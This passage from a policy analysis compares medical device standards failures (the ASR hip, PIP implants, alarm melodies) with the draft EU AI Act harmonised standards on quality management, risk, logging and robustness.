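| Steep cup | 2.65 | 0.37 | 4.5 |
| Centres half a millimetre apart | 4.62 | 5.47 | 9.5 |

The samples were small, sometimes only three hips per condition, but the differences are large. In the standard test, the resurfacing hip (a design that preserves more of the patient's bone) looked like the best of the three. With the centres apart, its wear rose more than fiftyfold, making it by far the worst. A surgeon can see a steep cup on an X-ray but not a half-millimetre shift. Al-Hajjar and colleagues cite a study of removed hips in which 67% of resurfacing hips showed edge loading. The share among hips still working is probably lower, since surgeons mostly remove the ones that have failed.

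DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, launched its ASR metal hips in Europe in 2003. *Out of joint* (Cohen, 2011), an investigation for the medical journal BMJ, reports that the hips met the European standards, which gave guidance on simulator tests. The rules didn't require a trial in patients. The hips reached the market on the argument that they were equivalent to existing ones, according to *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014).

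In some patients, DePuy's ASR hips shed metal particles that destroyed the surrounding muscle and bone. In 2007 the Australian joint registry reported that surgeons had to redo 5.2% of ASR resurfacing operations within two years, compared with a normal rate of about 1% a year. The registry warned DePuy and the Australian regulator 17 times between 2007 and 2009. DePuy recalled the hips worldwide in August 2010, after selling about 93,000.

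The company blamed the way surgeons positioned the cup. That may explain some of the failures, but surgeons who did many of these operations had the same failure rates as those who did few. Other designs also failed less often. *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* cites Australian data in which 10.9% of ASR resurfacing hips needed another operation within five years, against 4% of all other resurfacing hips. Critics had pointed to the ASR's unusually shallow cup as early as 2005. If surgeons routinely place cups a few degrees off, an implant has to tolerate that error and be tested for it.

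The standard was one cause among several. The ASR had a poor design, the manufacturer did not have to test it in patients before selling it, and the manufacturer resisted the registry's evidence for years. The wear test could have caught the problem in a laboratory, but its conditions were too favourable. *Can physical joint simulators be used to anticipate clinical wear problems* (Medley, 2016) concludes that published simulator results had indicated some risk before the ASR went on sale.

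ISO's *Implants for surgery — Wear of total hip-joint prostheses* (2018) added a test for edge loading eight years after the recall. The test tilts the cup to 55°. In one of its two conditions, it also sets the centres of the ball and cup 4 mm apart, with a spring that lets the ball slip onto the rim when the load drops. The laboratory must compare the new hip with at least three samples of a similar product that has performed well in patients. This comparison is a sensible substitute for a fixed limit when nobody knows how much wear is safe. But the standard sets no limit on how much worse than the reference a new hip may be, so the manufacturer and its notified body still have to decide what counts as failing.

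Tests may also need to measure more than wear. *Navigation-Assisted and Robotic Total Hip, Knee, and Unicompartmental Arthroplasty*, a recent review, describes an aged plastic liner that cracked at the rim under edge loading even though it lost less material than in the standard test.

### Industrial silicone in breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, obtained approval for breast implants filled with medical-grade silicone gel. It then filled most of them with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, by which time several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants. A British expert group concluded in 2012 that the implants were between two and six times as likely to rupture as other brands. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

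Changing the wording of a standard would not have prevented this, because PIP was not making the product it had described. But the checks were weak. The notified body, TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not examine PIP's business records or order tests of the implants. The purchase records could have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

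A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and the case (C-219/15) reached the EU's Court of Justice. In February 2017 the Court held that notified bodies had no general duty under the old directive to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they had to take all the necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. Regulation 2017/745 now requires at least one unannounced audit every five years.

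The PIP case shows how much a standard depends on someone checking the product. An assessor who sees only the documents can't tell whether they describe the product being sold. The lack of an outside check is a weakness of the AI Act for uses such as recruitment, where the provider assesses its own system.

### Alarm melodies that people could not tell apart

The 2006 edition of IEC 60601-1-8, a standard for alarms on medical equipment, included short melodies so that staff could recognise a problem by ear. The high-priority melodies all had five notes in the same rhythm, three and then two, and the machine played each melody twice. For example, the melody for low oxygen was C-B-A, G-F, and the one for a temperature problem was C-D-E, F-G.

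This is excellent as a technical specification. A laboratory can measure the pitch and timing of every note, and a device that plays the wrong melody for oxygen doesn't conform. The standard also gave a reason to believe the melodies would work. Its rationale, as copied in Har-El's *Subclause 6.3.3.1*, states that an average person can learn about six to eight of them. According to a note in Hebrew beside the text, this claim rests on a source from 1997, and a 2006 study contradicts it.

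Several studies between 2006 and 2008 found that clinicians struggled to learn the melodies even after repeated practice, and that those with musical training did better. In 2008 the designer of the melodies wrote that they needed replacing.

*The recognizability and localizability of auditory alarms* (Edworthy, Reid and colleagues) tested them against four alternatives. In two of the new sets, each sound resembled what it stood for. For instance, a drumming sound meant a heart problem, and a rattling pillbox meant a problem with a drug. One of these two sets also included a short signal to show that the sound was an alarm. A third set copied the rhythm of the spoken words, and the fourth used simple sounds that would still work on a poor loudspeaker.

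The researchers randomly assigned 194 people to one of the five sets. Each person heard ten alarms once with their names, then had to name them in ten rounds of ten. Only the first answer to each alarm counted. The analysis left out the two lower-priority alarms, which nearly everyone recognised or which differed little between sets.

People who heard the everyday sounds named about 80% of them correctly in the first round. The standard's melodies did worst of the five sets, and each of them except the general alarm scored below every sound in the other four. In a second experiment, 124 people sat in a circle of eight loudspeakers and had to say which one an alarm came from. Three of the four new sets were easier to locate than the standard's melodies, which matters on a ward with several beds.

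Most participants were students or members of the public in a quiet setting, so these results alone don't show what happens in a hospital. *Auditory icon alarms are more accurately and quickly identified* (2018) later tested twenty anaesthesia providers in a simulated clinical setting, and they identified everyday sounds more accurately and quickly than the standard melodies. UXPA's *Auditory Displays in Healthcare*, an article in a magazine for usability specialists, had suggested that such sounds were rare in healthcare because staff might mistake them for real events. That worry was reasonable, but a distinct signal that marks the sound as an alarm should reduce the danger.

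The 2020 amendment to the standard introduced everyday sounds of this kind. *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios*, a later experiment with volunteers, again found that people responded faster and more accurately to these sounds than to alarms based on the older standard. It also describes the older alarms as still common in medical devices.

The committee could have learned most of this before 2006 by asking a few dozen nurses to name the melodies. But standards writers had a history of relying on opinion. In the 1980s they rejected an earlier set of alarm sounds after interested parties listened to it over the telephone and gave their views. When researchers tested that set decades later, people found its sounds easier to identify than the melodies the committee had chosen instead.

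The three cases went wrong at different points. The hip implant test left out conditions that were common in patients. PIP, the breast implant manufacturer, lied and nobody caught it. The alarm committee wrote a precise requirement but gave little evidence that it helped anyone. Independent assessors could have exposed PIP, but they would have passed a device that played the alarm melodies correctly, whether or not the melodies helped.

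### New law, few cited standards

Regulation 2017/745, on medical devices, took full effect in May 2021. Regulation 2017/746, on tests of samples such as blood, followed a year later. Standards cited under the old directives gave no presumption of conformity under the new laws, so the Commission had to issue new citations for nearly everything.

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request in 2020, and they refused it. In spring 2021, only weeks before the first regulation took effect, they accepted a revised request that listed more than 200 standards to revise or write. The Commission cited the first standards in July 2021. Five were for medical devices, mostly on sterilisation, and a similar number were for diagnostic tests.

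Progress after that was slow. By spring 2024, the Commission had cited fewer than thirty standards for medical devices. They included ISO 14971 and ISO 13485, the quality management standard, but not IEC 60601-1, IEC 62304 or IEC 62366-1. The Commission moved the deadline for the whole programme from May 2024 to May 2028.

Sales of new devices continued because the regulation refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Manufacturers used the latest editions of international standards as evidence of this, and notified bodies assessed devices on that basis. Official guidance from 2021 allowed this. A maker of heart monitors could still test leakage current against IEC 60601-1, but it had no legal presumption of conformity to rely on if an authority disagreed.

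This arrangement worked tolerably well because the industry already had mature standards and assessors who had used them for decades. This suggests that a missing citation does less harm than a missing standard. JTC 21 is late with both. Most providers of AI systems for recruitment or credit have neither established test methods nor a notified body to tell them what it will accept.

The backlog also delays the use of improved standards, because a manufacturer who wants the presumption has to use the cited edition even if a newer one is better. The ISO edge-loading test for hips is useful but falls outside the system altogether. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for it lists no EU directive or regulation that the test supports.

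### What assessors apply to AI devices

Under Regulation 2017/745, a notified body must assess most software that helps doctors diagnose patients or choose treatments. To assess a program that looks for tumours in scans, the body would typically use the standards already described: ISO 13485 for the company's quality system, ISO 14971 for risk, IEC 62304 for the software and IEC 62366-1 for usability. A 2023 guidance document, BS/AAMI 34971, helps manufacturers apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. It covers hazards such as unrepresentative training data and doctors who trust the output too much. Notified bodies have also drawn up a common questionnaire for AI devices.

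None of these documents sets a minimum share of tumours that a program must find. The manufacturer proposes a figure, supports it with clinical evidence, and must convince the notified body that the benefit outweighs the risk. That is stricter than letting the provider judge itself, but two notified bodies could accept different figures for the same kind of program.

AI that inspects devices in the factory offers an example of how a number can enter this system without a standard that contains it. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, examine deep-learning systems that look for defects in high-risk products such as heart valves. ISO 13485 requires the manufacturer to define objective acceptance criteria in advance, but doesn't supply them. For high-risk inspections, manufacturers typically want 95% confidence that the system detects at least 99% of defects.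 If they allow no misses during the trial, the number of defective parts they need is

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The system therefore has to catch 299 defective parts in a row. An assessor can check this easily, and a system that misses one in fifty will almost certainly fail. Finding enough defective parts is difficult, because a good factory makes few defective heart valves. Zanon Diaz and colleagues describe the usual practice of adding artificial defects when real ones are unavailable. The calculation then holds only if the artificial defects are about as hard to spot as the real ones, much as the hip test held only for well-placed cups.

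A few medical standards do set accuracy requirements for a device's results, whatever method it uses. ISO 81060-2, which covers automatic blood pressure monitors, requires the manufacturer to compare the monitor with trained observers on at least 85 people. The average error may not exceed 5 millimetres of mercury, and the standard deviation of the errors may not exceed 8. A monitor that used a neural network would have to meet the same limits. The Commission itself has set minimum performance requirements for some diagnostic tests, such as those for HIV.

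In both cases the committee or the Commission knew what the device was for and had a trusted reference to compare it with. Some medical AI meets these conditions. For a program that detects tumours, biopsies can show which scans it got right, and specialists could agree on a minimum accuracy for a particular cancer and group of patients. Each use would need its own standard and a test set that manufacturers had not seen, and the set would have to be replaced as scanners and patients changed.

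## What do the AI Act standards written so far require?

By October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published only one AI Act standard, EN 18286. It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to make sure its products turn out as intended. The standard requires providers to set limits for their AI systems but lets them choose those limits.

### How the timetable slipped

The European Commission sent its first request, M/593, in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. JTC 21 therefore began drafting while legislators were still changing the law, and in September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The second request, M/613, is the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It covers the same ten areas but follows the wording of the final Act. The Commission called the subject "technically complex and novel",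 yet set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision. It required progress reports every three months, although it later told the Ombudsman that they were due every six months.

CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline by a wide margin. They did not open the public enquiry on the quality management draft until 30 October, according to Adam Leon Smith's newsletter *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027. Since the Commission can only cite standards it has requested, it will probably have to extend or replace the request if the other drafts are delayed past that date.

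In October 2025 the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC took steps to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They set up the small drafting group for the six most delayed drafts and changed what happens after the enquiry, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains. If the national vote is positive and the committee skips the Formal Vote, it will address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard rather than the one it is about to publish.

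This could save months, but it weakens the enquiry. Suppose an equality body comments that a draft lets providers test their software without any disabled applicants. Normally the committee would have to decide how to respond before publication. Under the October measures, it could publish the standard with the gap, and the Commission could cite it. JTC 21 is supposed to start on the next version immediately, but a revision could still take years. Some of the committee's experts had already protested against the drafting group. CEN and CENELEC point out that the enquiry stays open to everyone, but that is less reassuring if nobody has to act on the comments before publication.

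EN 18286 did not take this shortcut. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC published the standard in July, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Three months is quick compared with the 22 the Commission needed for the light-curtain standard.

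| Subject | Document | Article of the Act | Latest stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| Logging methods | ISO/IEC 24970 | Supports 12 | Final draft by May 2026 |
| Data sets | prEN 18284 | 10 | In development |
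| Bias | prEN 18283 | Supports 10 | In development |
| Transparency and human oversight | Originally part of prEN 18229-1 | 13 and 14 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | In development |
| Testing of language systems | ISO/IEC 23282 | Supports 15 | In development |
| Testing of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Supports 15 | In development |
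| Conformity assessment | Framework standard | 43 | In development |

### Ten clauses on quality management

CEN and CENELEC sell the final text of EN 18286, but anyone can read the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025). The draft defines quality as meeting the legal requirements, whereas ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, also includes customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, an employer's satisfaction with software that quickly rejects older applicants would not count toward the software's quality.

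The table applies the three tests to ten clauses of the draft. Nine are process requirements, and the tenth, on instructions, requires information for users. None sets a test method or a performance limit for the AI system itself. If assessors would not agree on who complies with a clause, the other two tests don't apply to it.

| Clause | What the provider must do | Agreement | Failure | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
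| 4.4.3 | Document how the system meets each essential requirement, with evidence where no cited standard covers it | Mostly | Yes | Weak link |
| 5.3.3 | Make a specific role accountable for approving risk controls | Yes | Yes | Weak link |
| 8.1 | Run a risk management system that aims at a high level of protection | No | | |
| 8.3.2.1 | Turn the law into system requirements that are complete, unambiguous and verifiable | Partly | Yes | Plausible |
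| 8.4.1 | Write repeatable test plans with limits for passing | Mostly | Yes | Depends on the limits |
| 8.4.2 | Finish validation before the system goes on sale | Yes | Yes | Depends on the limits |
| 8.5 | Set up data procedures "as appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | No | | |
| 8.7.2 | Supply clear instructions, including how often to maintain the system | Partly | Yes | Plausible |
| 9.4.7 | Define which events or deviations count as a breach of its objectives | Mostly | Yes | Depends on the limits |
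| 9.5.1 | Report serious incidents within 2, 10 or 15 days | Mostly | Yes | Plausible |

The testing clause matters most for how a system behaves. The plan has to suit the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and describe the test conditions so that someone else can repeat the test. It also has to contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the result. Imagine three companies that sell software for sorting job applications:

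- Company A tries the software on a few applications and decides that it looks fine. It fails, because it has no test plan and no limit.
- Company B allows the software to wrongly reject up to 30% of qualified applicants. A careful, repeatable test gives 28%, so it passes.
- Company C allows 5%, and its test gives 6%. It fails until it improves the software or loosens the limit.

The clause would catch A, which is useful because some companies probably work like that. But it would also pass B's software and fail C's, even though C's wrongly rejects far fewer people. The draft requires a review of whether the system requirements are adequate, but the provider does that review too. Evidence that 30% is too high has to come from outside this standard.

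The incident clause is the only one of the ten with fixed numbers. Providers have two days to report an incident involving critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for anything else. The draft doesn't specify when these periods begin. The Act counts from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident, but a company that relied on the draft alone could count from the day it works out that its system was probably involved, and report too late. The Commission's checklist discourages standards from repeating legal requirements, presumably because a small omission can change their meaning.

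The records that clauses like these require can be valuable after something goes wrong. If B's test plan is on file, an authority investigating complaints can see that the company knowingly accepted a 30% error rate. Without a plan, the company could claim that it did not know the error rate. But as in the breast implant case, records help only if someone looks at them, and for recruitment software an authority would have to ask for them after the product is sold.

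### What the citation is worth

The annex that links the draft to the law is fairly clear about what the draft doesn't cover. The draft covers the duty to have a risk management system only if the provider also uses one that complies with Article 9. It doesn't cover the rule that a provider's quality system should be in proportion to the firm's size. The Commission asked that other standards, particularly this one, fully cover the technical documentation required by Article 11, but the annex lists only the first sentence of that article as covered.

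A provider that follows EN 18286 can expect authorities to presume that it runs an adequate quality management system, but not that its software is accurate or robust, or that people can oversee it. The standard gives companies a clearer route to showing that they comply with Article 17, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything." CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) promises consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI" and lists human oversight among the topics the standard addresses. In the draft, oversight is one item in a list of subjects for which the provider must write its own requirements, so consumers are safer only if the provider writes good requirements.

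The published scope adds that the standard is mainly for providers of high-risk systems, whatever their sector, and drops the draft's mention of improvement. The second change may have resolved a contradiction in the draft, where one clause said that providers "shall" continually improve their quality management system and another said that they "should".

### Advice that nobody can fail

The choice of verb matters even more in the draft's provisions on consulting outsiders. A provider "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, which recommends only that the provider think about doing so. In a related example about software for recruiting or managing workers, the draft says "it is essential to consult workers and workers' representatives". But examples aren't binding, so a provider that consulted no workers would still conform.

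An annex describes in useful detail how to consult people the system could harm. It covers identifying them, giving them enough information to respond, starting before design begins and telling them afterwards what came of the consultation. However, the annex is informative, meaning that it isn't binding, and its main verb is "should". It uses the still weaker "can" for setting up a confidential channel where the provider's staff can report concerns.

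By contrast, clauses about the company's own organisation usually say "shall". Top management must establish a quality policy, assign responsibilities and make sure resources are available. One exception helps people outside the company by requiring the provider's monitoring after sale to draw on feedback from affected persons. A provider of recruitment software could fail this requirement by collecting feedback only from employers. Meeting it properly would be hard because many rejected applicants don't know that the software assessed them.

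These recommendations may still improve practice. A conscientious company will find the annex helpful, and an employer buying recruitment software could make consultation a condition of the contract. But the recommendations have no effect on the companies least inclined to consult workers.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 partly because the international standard and the AI Act define risk differently. The standard defines it as the effect of uncertainty, which includes threats to the organisation's own objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm.

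Suppose a company discovers that its software might discriminate against applicants with foreign names. The Act requires the company to reduce the risk that applicants are treated unfairly. A company thinking about risk to itself might instead buy insurance against lawsuits and lost customers, which wouldn't help the applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess how a system affects individuals and society, so a company that follows it wouldn't necessarily overlook the applicants. But the organisation's objectives shape the whole management system under that standard, whereas Article 17 exists to ensure compliance with the law.

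The Commission's 2025 request allows harmonised standards to build on international ones only if they are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. JTC 21 followed that rule by adapting parts of ISO/IEC 42001. The draft's clauses on top management, quality policy and quality objectives are modified versions of ISO/IEC 42001 clauses, and the clause on documenting nonconformities is identical. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) described the two standards as "same family, different object". A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can probably reuse many of its procedures but will have to change their purpose.

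### A risk standard without a risk level

EN 18286 leaves the details of risk management to prEN 18228. That draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to "establish objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so it provides no threshold for rejecting Company B's 30%. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, takes the same approach, and the draft uses its definition of the risk management file.

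A criterion can be "objective" without being any good. "We accept no unreasonable disadvantage to women" is not objective, because two people could apply it differently. "The software may wrongly reject at most 2 percentage points more qualified women than qualified men" is much more objective, but it would be equally objective with a limit of 20 points. Assessors could therefore agree on whether a company has clear criteria and has applied them, but disagree completely about whether the criteria are any good.

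A medical device company has to persuade a notified body that its criteria are sensible, but for most of the AI Act's listed uses, no outside body has to accept the provider's criteria before sale. The provider must take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account, which might rule out a 30% error rate if competitors achieve 5%. But for many uses nobody has published comparable error rates, so an authority would struggle to prove what the state of the art is.

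The draft covers in detail how providers should set criteria. It has separate processes for individual remaining risks and for the overall remaining risk, and both must cover fundamental rights as well as health and safety. One annex deals with criteria for interference with fundamental rights, and another with the objective evidence behind the criteria. Both annexes are informative, meaning that they aren't binding. If they contained binding rules, such as a duty to compare the software with the recruiters it replaces, an assessor could check choices that are now left to the provider.

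The most promising part may be the hierarchy of risk control. Article 9 of the Act already requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible before they turn to other controls and to information for deployers. A provider that learns its software marks people down for gaps in their employment should first try to remove that effect, rather than just warn employers about it in the manual. Assessors may find this harder to check than the similar rule for machinery in ISO 12100, because removing the effect could make the software less accurate, and the provider could argue that no feasible fix exists.

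### What belongs in a log

Logging is easier to standardise, because an assessor can run the system and see what it records. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the enquiry draft of prEN 18229-1, groups events by the reason for recording them: to analyse hazardous situations, to notice changes that might require a new assessment, to monitor the system after sale, and to help deployers monitor it in use.

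For most systems, the draft sets requirements for how providers decide which events to log, and they have to reassess that choice over time. This leaves room for very different logs. One provider of recruitment software might log every score, with the version of the model that produced it. Another might log only when each batch of applications started and finished. If an applicant complains six months later, only the first log would help reconstruct what happened. Whether the second provider conforms will depend on how strictly the final text ties events to their purposes.

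The draft is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face from a watchlist in a crowd. Article 12 of the Act lists what these systems must log: the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The draft has a separate subsection for each. An assessor could run a single search and fail the system if any of the four is missing from the log. The log lets an investigator find out who approved a false match, though it can't prevent one. Reviewers who know this may take more care.

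Of the three documents, this is the closest to a requirement on the AI system itself. A good standard could still add to the legal minimum. Bisconti and Galisai want logs to include the thresholds applied, which Article 12 doesn't mention. A face-recognition system scores how similar two faces are and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. If an operator lowers the threshold, the system will match more suspects but also more innocent people. Without the threshold in the log, an investigator might blame the software for a false match that the operator's setting caused.

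### Did the committee fix what the Commission found?

In its February 2025 review of all the drafts, the European Commission criticised the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

The standards written so far still vary a lot in their level of detail. The clauses on test plans and incident reports are specific enough to check, but the data management clause lists ten kinds of operation, from acquisition to retention, and requires procedures for them "as appropriate". The separate standard on data sets may add more precise rules.

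How the standards fit together remained a problem. A normative reference makes some or all of another document part of a standard's requirements. The Commission's 2025 request says that standards should avoid chains of such references because they make it hard to tell what a company has to do. Yet the May 2026 draft on risk management has a normative reference to the logging draft, which refers back to the risk management draft and to EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 24970. A company that buys the risk management standard may therefore need three more documents to follow it. And if the Commission refused to cite the logging standard, it would have to work out what that meant for the presumption of conformity attached to the risk management standard.

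The risk management draft also refers to the logging draft by its old title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight", although that document now covers only logging. The quality management draft uses the data set standard's number for the conformity assessment framework. These mistakes are easy to correct, and finding them is one purpose of a public enquiry, but they suggest that the committee was still changing its overall plan when the individual texts were well advanced.

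Splitting up the logging document may have been a response to the criticism of structure and scope. The split lets logging go ahead without waiting for agreement on human oversight. The Commission has since cited EN 18286, so it presumably considered that standard's final text good enough on all three points.

### Systems that change after sale

A provider can keep changing an AI system after release, for example by retraining it every month. Under the Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The quality management draft suggests that providers can plan ahead by describing the expected changes, the data and tests for each update, the limits it must meet, and the risks it might introduce.

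For instance, a recruitment company could plan to retrain its model monthly and release the new version only if its error rate on a fixed set of applications stays below 5% for both men and women. An assessor could check each release against this rule. Such plans are one of the better ideas in the draft, but almost every sentence about them uses "can", so they are optional. A company without one would still have to review the consequences of each change under the general rules.

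AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks in several steps, are harder to deal with. Suppose an agent that screens applications gains access to a web search tool. Its intended purpose hasn't changed, but it may now find an applicant's photographs, religion or trade union membership. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the provider originally foresaw and whether the system still meets the requirements, so two assessors could easily disagree. The draft requires providers to review unintended changes as well as planned ones, but they may not notice the unintended ones.

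Many providers also build on a model that they rent from a larger company. The draft requires them to ensure that supplied components "remain within the control" of their quality management system. Read literally, this would be demanding, because a recruitment company with ten employees can't decide when Google or OpenAI updates a model. It could buy a fixed version or, if the supplier announces updates, repeat its tests after each one. Assessors who accept a clause in the supply contract as sufficient control would pass many companies that a stricter assessor would fail.

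Bisconti and Galisai propose that AI systems able to trigger outside actions log each tool they use, the settings they give it and what it returns. An investigator could then see that the screening agent had searched for an applicant's name and found a union website. For providers to log this reliably, the logging standard would have to name tool calls as events to record instead of letting each provider decide.

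### Can a standard for all AI systems contain limits?

Besides the difficulty of reaching agreement, the drafts may contain so few numbers because, as Bisconti and Galisai argue, numerical limits belong in sector standards, which they call profiles. A profile for clinical software might require the system to detect a minimum share of sick patients and to give reliable confidence estimates for each demographic group. A profile for rail could use the same tests with different limits, so laboratories would need only one set of methods.

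The argument is right about error rates, and it fits the wording of the Commission's request, which allows specifications based on processes or methods. Where applicable, these specifications must include test procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". A committee that delivers only methods can therefore claim to have followed the request, as long as assessors can verify the results.

But the argument doesn't rule out numbers in a horizontal standard that concern the quality of the evidence, since these can be the same in every sector. Suppose a provider tests its software on 20 cases, gets 18 right and declares an accuracy of 90%. The true figure could plausibly be as low as 68%, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. If the software gets 1,800 right out of 2,000, the lower end rises to about 89%. A horizontal standard could require every provider to declare the lower end of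 the interval. That would push providers to test more thoroughly without deciding how accurate an exam-scoring system has to be. Bisconti and Galisai themselves suggest confidence intervals for safety-related measurements.

They also explain how a test could be repeatable even though many AI systems give different answers to the same question. The laboratory would run the system many times under controlled variations and check that the measured error rate stayed within a stated range. A standard could set the same minimum number of runs and the same method of calculating the range for all sectors. Company B could still choose 30% as its limit, but it could no longer pass because of one lucky test.

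The larger weakness is that the sector profiles still have to be written. Of the drafts in the table, only the two on language systems and computer vision are narrower than AI in general, and they cover technologies rather than uses. None deals specifically with recruitment, education or credit, where providers assess themselves and most need an outside limit. Machinery committees had decades to write theirs and could build on older national rules.

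The Commission's request does little to speed this up. Under the request, standards "may" include specifications for particular sectors. It also announces such requirements for human oversight and accuracy, but its section on oversight contains none. For accuracy, CEN and CENELEC must establish measures and suitable levels for certain AI systems "where justified". If they decide that no levels are justified yet, they can deliver everything the Commission ordered without setting any limit for software that sorts job applications.

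## Can a standard make an AI system robust?

Any limit that the AI Act standards place on how a system behaves belongs under Article 15, which concerns the system itself. The article requires the system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If the system keeps learning after sale, the provider must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased output becomes training data. For example, a recruitment program that learns from its own shortlists could steadily amplify a bias it started with.

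The Act doesn't specify which kind of performance has to hold up, against what, or how far it may drop. The phrase "as resilient as possible" is no clearer about when developers can stop than "as far as possible" was for makers of medical devices. Extra resilience can also reduce accuracy. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) cites batch normalisation, a common technique for training neural networks, which can improve a model's accuracy but makes some models easier to attack. Article 15 requires both accuracy and resilience, and the developer has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

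### Robust in what respect, and against what?

ISO defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". No system can do this. Even the best camera, for example, can't capture an image in total darkness. To make the idea testable, Tamponi and colleagues divide it into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". Someone has to choose a measure of performance, list the disturbances the system must withstand, and decide how far performance may drop.

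The right measure depends on which mistakes matter. A filter for children's videos should block some harmless videos rather than show a harmful one, so the share of harmful videos among those it lets through has to stay low. A shop may accept many false alarms from a camera system that catches most shoplifters, but the customers the system wrongly accuses might prefer a different measure.

The list of disturbances matters just as much. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a program for kidney cancer against six kinds of deliberate manipulation. In the other, researchers trained a program for tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both studies measured how well the program classified images before and after the disturbance. The tuberculosis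 results don't show how the program would handle manipulated images, but its developer could still honestly claim to have tested it for robustness.

Even with both choices made, a standard that limits how far accuracy can drop also needs to set a minimum accuracy. A program that rejects every job applicant is perfectly stable but useless for hiring. A program whose accuracy falls from 60% to 59% loses less than one that falls from 95% to 90%, but any employer would prefer the second.

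Tamponi and colleagues also separate natural disturbances, such as fog, typing errors or a new hospital scanner, from attacks, in which someone searches for a change to the input that produces the wrong answer. Random testing is a good way to estimate natural failures but a poor way to assess security. If a system fails on one in a million random changes, that is reassuring about fog, but much less so about an attacker, who looks for the one change that works and then uses it repeatedly.

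### From one draft to two projects

JTC 21 first planned to cover accuracy and robustness in a single document, Part 2 of its trustworthiness framework. According to ETUC, the working group circulated a revised text in December 2025, reviewed the last requests for changes in late January 2026, and was due to send the result to the Commission around the end of February. The public enquiry would have come next.

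The joint draft appears never to have got that far. In March the Serbian standards body, ISS (2026), added a new part on transparency and human oversight to its catalogue. By July, Part 2 covered transparency and Part 3 covered human oversight, and a Luxembourg data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed no part on accuracy or robustness. According to CEN-CENELEC project entries, work began on 4 August on a separate Part 4 for accuracy and Part 5 for robustness. Neither entry lists a draft. The German catalogue contains a draft of Part 2 dated January 2027 and titled "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract describes transparency, so it is probably the transparency draft under the old title.

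These entries give no reason for the split. One possible reason is that the Commission's request treats accuracy and robustness as separate areas. The Commission had already criticised the structure of the drafts and may have objected again when it received the joint text. The committee also seems to have been short of specialists at some point, since an undated StandICT.eu notice, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, describes the project as "urgently looking for experts".

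The description of the work has changed too. According to an early CEN-CENELEC summary, the joint draft would include "a method to contextualize" its requirements for particular domains or applications. The summary of Part 4 mentions requirements and guidance for accuracy but no such method, and describes the document as not specific to any sector. The summary is only a few lines long, so the full text may still include the method. If it doesn't, providers will have less help deciding what the general requirements mean for exam scoring or credit.

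Separate documents may be easier to finish, but if Part 5 measures robustness as a drop in accuracy, it has to use the measures in Part 4. The committee would then have to repeat those measures in Part 5 or lengthen the chain of references that the Commission wants to avoid.

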